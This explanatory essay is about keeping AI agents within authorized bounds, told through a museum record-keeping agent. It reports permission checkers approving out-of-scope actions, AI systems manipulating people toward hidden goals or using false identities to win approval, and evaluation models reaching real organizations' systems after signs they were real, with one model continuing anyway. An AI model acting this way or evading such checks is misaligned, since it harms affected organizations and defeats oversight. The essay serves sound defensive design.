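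Developers have responded to the burden of permission prompts by having a second model approve actions for the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The researchers gave the agents 128 software operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded every action sent to a checker. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything outside the set that the benchmark's answer key allowed.

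Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions, and none blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than legitimate ones. Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products.

Most of the errors occurred because the users' requests left out a rule. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files connected to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved. A careful human reading the same request could easily have made the same mistake. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's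 tools had returned.

The researchers then added one statement to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: before → after | Legitimate actions blocked: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

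The "before" figures differ slightly from those in the original runs because the checkers don't always repeat their decisions. Codex has a range because the researchers ran its second test twice.

Using a stronger checking model did not make up for the missing rule. It didn't reduce wrong approvals in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, wrong approvals fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which the product counts as a block. As a result, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

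The statements also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope spelled out, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. For the museum, this suggests writing "publish only records whose donors have agreed in writing" into the task itself, so that the agent and anyone who approves its requests can see the rule.

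Checkers sometimes approved actions even after identifying them as poorly authorized. In one test of Codex with explicit rules, its checker gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A museum employee might likewise publish without a minor donor's agreement because the harm seems small. If the rule is that the donor must agree, a lack of agreement has to be enough to stop publication, however small the harm seems.

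These tests used honest requests and complete rules taken from an answer key. Real owners would have to write their own rules and would leave things out. Yang and colleagues also didn't test an agent that adapted its requests to what the checker had approved before.

### Widening the menu because the agent is useful

People may add actions to a menu without any persuasion. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that developers could avoid much of the danger of AI agents by building "tool AI" instead. "Tool" here means a whole AI system that works out options and shows them to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for instance, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

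The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because waiting for a person to read and carry out each suggestion is slow and expensive. A system that can act can also choose what to try next and learn from the result, which should make it more capable. Even if people began with tools, they would have reasons to turn them into agents. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a different objection, that even answering a question requires a goal-directed search for the right answer. This seems less of a problem for the museum, because such a search doesn't by itself give a system any reason to influence the staff.

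The economic argument applies to the museum. Suppose the agent prepares 40 records a week and a staff member takes five minutes to check and publish each one. That takes three hours and 20 minutes a week. After six months without a mistake, somebody will suggest giving the agent the publishing tool, and the idea will sound sensible.

The clean history is weaker evidence about the agent than it looks, because the agent and the staff produced it together, and some records may have been safe to publish only because a person checked them. Before dropping the check, the museum should look at how often staff had to correct or refuse a request. If few confidential records came up, even a perfect history of publishing ordinary ones is little evidence of how the agent would handle a confidential one.

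The museum also has options between full access and none. It could add a tool that publishes only records marked in the museum's database as free of restrictions, which would provide most of the time savings. As with the "ready" mark on notes, the agent must not be able to change this marking. The permission could also expire after the exhibition, so keeping it would require a new decision.

### Approval from outside the conversation

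Separation of duties divides a sensitive action so that nobody can complete it alone. At the museum, a curator who works with the agent could request publication, but only the registrar, who keeps the donor agreements, could approve it. Changes to the menu should be divided the same way, because the curator who wants to save three hours a week shouldn't decide alone whether the agent can publish.

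How much a second person helps depends on what they see. If two people each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, both will miss only 1%. But if they read the same misleading message, or the registrar assumes that the curator has checked, both could miss close to 10%. The registrar should therefore look at the record and the original agreement, without relying on a summary from the agent or the curator, since a curator whom the agent has persuaded will sincerely repeat its argument.

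The AI-box rules excluded this safeguard. Yudkowsky suggested later versions in which the AI would have to persuade a committee, or in which a gatekeeper could report a private conversation to the others. An approver who never talks to the agent is even harder to influence, because the agent cannot directly flood them with claims or give them months of friendly help.

An observer outside the conversation can also help, even without the power to block anything. Wachowiak and colleagues gave half of their participants a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them about possible manipulation. The manipulating AI achieved its hidden goal in 30.4% of cases with a warden, compared with 65.4% without one, even though the warden was a weaker model. The warden cut the manipulator's success rate by 39 percentage points in the file-access scenario. It helped least in the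 hiring scenario, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant.

When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden's warnings made people less likely to reach the right decision, by 8.6 percentage points on average. Some of that caution was useful, though. People who hesitated to give an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it particular files instead, in effect applying the principle of least privilege.

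Approvers also need to know who is asking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that used false identities to ask a person for approval, but the person refused. The museum should count an approval only if it comes from a staff member's own account, and the agent should be unable to create or use such accounts.

A registrar who has to approve everything will face the same fatigue as anyone else, and will know less than the curator about why a record matters. The museum could require the second approval only for records with any donor restriction and let staff publish the rest on their own. Someone still has to mark the restricted records correctly, and that person shouldn't work from the agent's notes.

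## Does the protection last as agents become more capable?

Suppose the museum has made the repairs described so far. The nightly program publishes only notes with a staff mark, the registrar approves restricted records, and the agent keeps its original four tools. Then the supplier replaces the agent's language model with a better one. Even with the same tools, the agent may now be able to cause effects it couldn't cause before.

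### How reach grows under a fixed menu

The round-by-round calculation uses the owner's written rules to find an upper limit on what an agent can do with its permissions. A weak agent stays well below this limit because it overlooks paths or makes mistakes along them, while a more capable agent gets closer to it.

This matters most on long paths. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ends the attempt, it completes a path of n steps with probability pⁿ.

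| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent with 99% reliability at each step would complete a 100-step path more than a third of the time. An owner might reasonably have called that path impractical after watching an agent with 90% reliability fail at it a thousand times. Real agents would probably do better than these figures because they can often recover from a mistake.

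A more capable agent can also infer more from what it reads. The museum's old agent might never have connected its notes with the public website, but a new one could notice that its sentences appear there the morning after someone marks a note "ready". It could also work out that the year of a gift and the donor's home town and profession together identify one person, even if each fact appears in a different note. Staff who approved the notes one at a time would see nothing wrong with any of them.

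A more capable agent can also work for longer. An agent that loses track after an hour has to find a way to reach the hidden action within that hour, but one that works for weeks can try something, wait for the result and come back to it.

A capable agent may even find rules that the owner left out of the calculation. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in, so anyone who had tested the network only against that model would have thought it secure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found a way in on every run they completed. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so this shows what the models can do, not how the public versions behave.

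### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures part of this growth with the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work unattended.

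METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (reported in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year.

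Progress was slower from 2019 through 2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with only about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By November, models had reached roughly 40 hours.

The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any single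 measurement.

Agents are also worse at work that calls for judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research and judged none of them good enough to use. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks their models can complete with 80% reliability. His estimates were only about nine minutes for Google's models and about 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

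That gap is less comforting when the task is to cause a forbidden effect. An agent can easily check whether a record has become visible on a website, so this task is more like the verifiable ones that agents do best. An employer may want an agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time, but a single success is enough to expose a donor's name. An owner should therefore worry about tasks on which the agent succeeds 1% of the time, which are longer than the tasks in METR's headline figures.

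### A one-in-10,000 chance, repeated

Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the forbidden effect in any given run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the hidden action on each run, independent of other runs, the chance that it finds the action at least once is about 10% after 1,000 runs and more than 99% after 50,000. A museum that starts its agent 40 times a day would reach 10,000 runs in 250 days, and a company running many copies could reach that number in an afternoon.

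However, repeated runs of one agent on the same task often aren't independent. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This can change the risk a great deal. Suppose one museum in 100 has an open path, which the agent finds in 1% of its runs there, and the other 99 have none. The average chance is still one in 10,000 per run. If 10,000 museums each run the agent once, the chance that at least one name gets out is still about 63%. But if a single museum runs the agent 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that no name gets out, because the museum has no open path, and a 1% chance that it has one, which the agent is almost certain to find.

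Ten thousand runs without an incident are therefore fairly good evidence that this agent won't find a path to the hidden action in this museum. They are much weaker evidence about next year's model, or about the same model after someone connects a new program to the notes folder.

Runs can also influence one another. If an agent saves notes on what failed, its next run can use them, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. The chance falls if staff read about the failed attempts and close the path.

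Completely removing an ability is attractive because, if the ability really is gone, the agent's chance of using it is zero over any number of attempts.

### Internet access that nobody had removed

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what happened when models had internet access that Anthropic thought they lacked. Anthropic tests its models with hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into fictional systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments.

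After OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of these affected the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In the most serious one, the model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

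The three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

| Model | What its reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The system was real, though in two of the four runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation after all | Continued, and gained access to a company it hadn't known existed |
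| An internal research model | The systems were simulated, until late in the run it concluded that its target was real | Stopped without being asked |

The research model was the newest of the three, so the results fit the idea that more capable models handle such situations better. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the models faced different exercises that weren't designed as a comparison. The research model had also broken into a real system before it stopped.

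Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This seems mostly right about the cause, but Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

The false statement was probably worse than saying nothing. A model that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat every system it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic suggests that telling the models they had access might have changed their behavior, and that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet. The museum would make the same mistake if it told its agent that notes never leave the building while the nightly program was still copying them to the website. A well-meaning agent could then write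 a donor's name in a note because it thought the note was private.

Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. The average failure rate, about one run in 23,500, is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular exercise.

The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic lists carefully checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began as one measure that could have helped. Even trying to load an outside page from one of the evaluation machines would presumably have revealed the problem.

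The museum can run a similar test. It could invent a donor with an unusual name, mark the record confidential and have someone try each known path using the agent's own account, since an administrator's may have different access. The next morning, someone would look for the name on the website from a computer outside the museum. A successful test shows only that those paths were closed that night, so the museum would need to repeat it after every relevant change.

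### Limits, motives, services and proofs

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examines several forms of capability control. A summary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes four of them:

- Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the world.
- Incentives make cooperation the AI's best choice.
- Stunting gives the AI less memory, speed or information.
- Tripwires shut the AI down if it crosses some boundary.

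Leaving an action off a menu is a mild form of boxing. It also faces the dilemma Bostrom raises about stunting, which is that too much stunting makes the AI useless and too little lets it overcome the handicap. Limiting information is an especially uncertain safeguard because a very capable AI might infer a great deal from data that looks narrow.

Bostrom's most precise proposal uses incentives. People create a set of secret number sequences before building the AI, and make receiving them its final goal. The first sequence gives the AI 99% of the maximum value it could obtain, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. If defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next sequence, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI does better by cooperating. But the AI might take dangerous precautions in case the people handing out the sequences make a mistake or lose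 their jobs.

Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary aid. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's notes on a later chapter of his book, explains that nobody can restrain a superintelligence forever, so people have to get it to adopt suitable values. *Superintelligence 13*, written for an online reading group on the book, adds that safely boxing one AI doesn't stop somebody less careful from building an unrestricted one. Its main objection to this pessimism is that a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one, or might help people reach a more stable situation while the controls still work.

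The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options. People can remove an option by changing the AI's abilities or its environment. If they rely on motivation, the AI must turn down a dangerous option when it really has one, and nobody can safely test that beforehand. Controlling its options well enough avoids this problem because the AI never has a dangerous one. Carlsmith thinks researchers have paid too little attention to options, especially for AIs not far above human level.

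The main difficulty is that a much more capable AI could think of strategies that people wouldn't anticipate, or even recognize while they were under way. Carlsmith doubts that people could block them all with help from only weak AIs. Stronger AIs might help them do so, but then the protection depends on those AIs not siding with the one they are supposed to restrain.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that people could get very advanced abilities without building a general agent. They would use many AI services, each with a definite task and limited time and resources. At the museum, one service might tidy records and another might draft the newsletter, and neither would have a goal that extended beyond its task. But somebody will want to connect the services, for much the same reasons Branwen gave for turning tools into agents. Bounded tasks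 make a search for substitutes for the hidden action less likely, but the owner still has to check the connected services together.

In 2023, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a stricter approach, in which people would run a powerful AI's programs and hardware only with a mathematical proof that they obey given rules. The approach relies on the fact that even a highly intelligent AI can't do something that is truly impossible. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so people could let an AI they don't trust search for it.

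A proof, including the one for seL4, covers only what its authors managed to define. The museum might be able to prove that the nightly program publishes nothing without a valid staff mark, but it has no formula for whether a paragraph would let a neighbor guess who gave the painting. Proofs therefore seem most useful for small, stable parts of a system that everything else depends on.

These disagreements are mostly about AIs far more capable than a museum's record keeper. For current agents, it may be more useful to follow Bostrom's conclusion, as *Superintelligence 14* reports it, and ask which set of control methods suits the situation rather than which single method is best.

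### What can stand behind a hidden action

An owner who hides an action can back this up with four other safeguards, which hold up differently as the agent improves.

| Safeguard | Example at the museum | What happens as the agent improves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check where the effect occurs | The nightly program publishes only the exact version that staff marked | It covers new paths too, if they pass through the check | A path goes around the program, or staff approve something they shouldn't |
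| Removed authority | The agent's account can't open confidential records | Skill doesn't help unless the software has a flaw | Somebody else with access passes the contents on |
| Physical absence | Confidential names exist only in a paper ledger | The agent has no file to find | Someone scans the ledger, or the agent infers a name from other records |
| An agent that doesn't want the effect | The agent leaves donors' names out of anything public | It may recognize and avoid more paths | It has a false belief, follows a planted instruction or has a goal nobody noticed |

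Jing and colleagues find that researchers are moving from boundaries that a prompt only describes toward boundaries that a system's structure enforces. They also recommend separating an agent's decision from its execution, so that something can check, delay or block an action before it takes effect.

The best place for such a check is where all the paths meet, as the notes do at the nightly program. A host's memory of denied effects works on the same principle. The newsletter doesn't pass through the nightly program, so it needs its own check.

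Removing an agent's authority works without any judgment about content, but an agent that can't open confidential records may be unable to do part of its job. As agents get better at finding software flaws, an owner also has to take more care that the access control works.

Physical absence is a stronger safeguard, because no flaw in the museum's software can reveal a name that exists only on paper. It can still fail in ways that are easy to overlook. IEET's summary gives the example of an AI sealed in a machine with no network connection, which might still send radio signals by moving electrons inside its processors. That is hardly a concern for the museum, where the safeguard is more likely to fail because a new employee types the ledger into a spreadsheet.

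The agent's own motives can protect against paths that nobody has listed, such as the three harmless notes that together identify a donor. No other safeguard in the table does this well. But an owner can't inspect a motive as easily as a permission, and Anthropic's incidents show that good behavior depends on accurate beliefs. In those incidents, one misunderstanding weakened two safeguards, because it left the connection open and led Anthropic to tell the models that the connection was closed.

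Safeguards add more protection when they don't rely on the same assumption. If the nightly program and the agent both depend on a single "confidential" field in the database, one typing error in that field defeats both.

### When to review the menu

A yearly review would be too slow at the current pace. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, so a review every quarter would be more sensible. Some changes shouldn't wait even that long:

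| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model or a major update | Paths that the old model failed to find or complete |
| Longer runs, more runs or a longer memory | Slow paths, and small chances that repetition makes large |
| A new tool, or new abilities in an old one | Every combination with the existing tools |
| A new reader of the agent's output | What that program, agent or person can do in response |
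| New permissions for someone the agent can contact | Whether a request to them could now produce the effect |
| A failed absence test or an unexpected attempt | Whether the same mistake exists elsewhere |
| News that a similar model has done something the owner thought impossible | Every safeguard that relied on that assumption |

News about AI capabilities is easy to overlook as a reason to review a safeguard, because nothing inside the organization has changed. AISI published its Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculus for all organizations. An owner whose safeguard assumes that no agent could break a particular access control should review that safeguard after news like this.

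The tests should also resemble the agent's real work. Jing and colleagues note that many systems look safer in one-shot evaluations than in realistic sessions. A museum that tried five quick requests after an update would learn little about how the agent behaves over weeks of work on the catalog.

Reviews can become a nuisance. Bostrom worried that developers would weaken tripwires that kept interrupting their work. The museum can reduce the temptation to weaken its reviews by keeping the old model running until the new one has been reviewed, so that the curator doesn't lose the agent a week before an exhibition.
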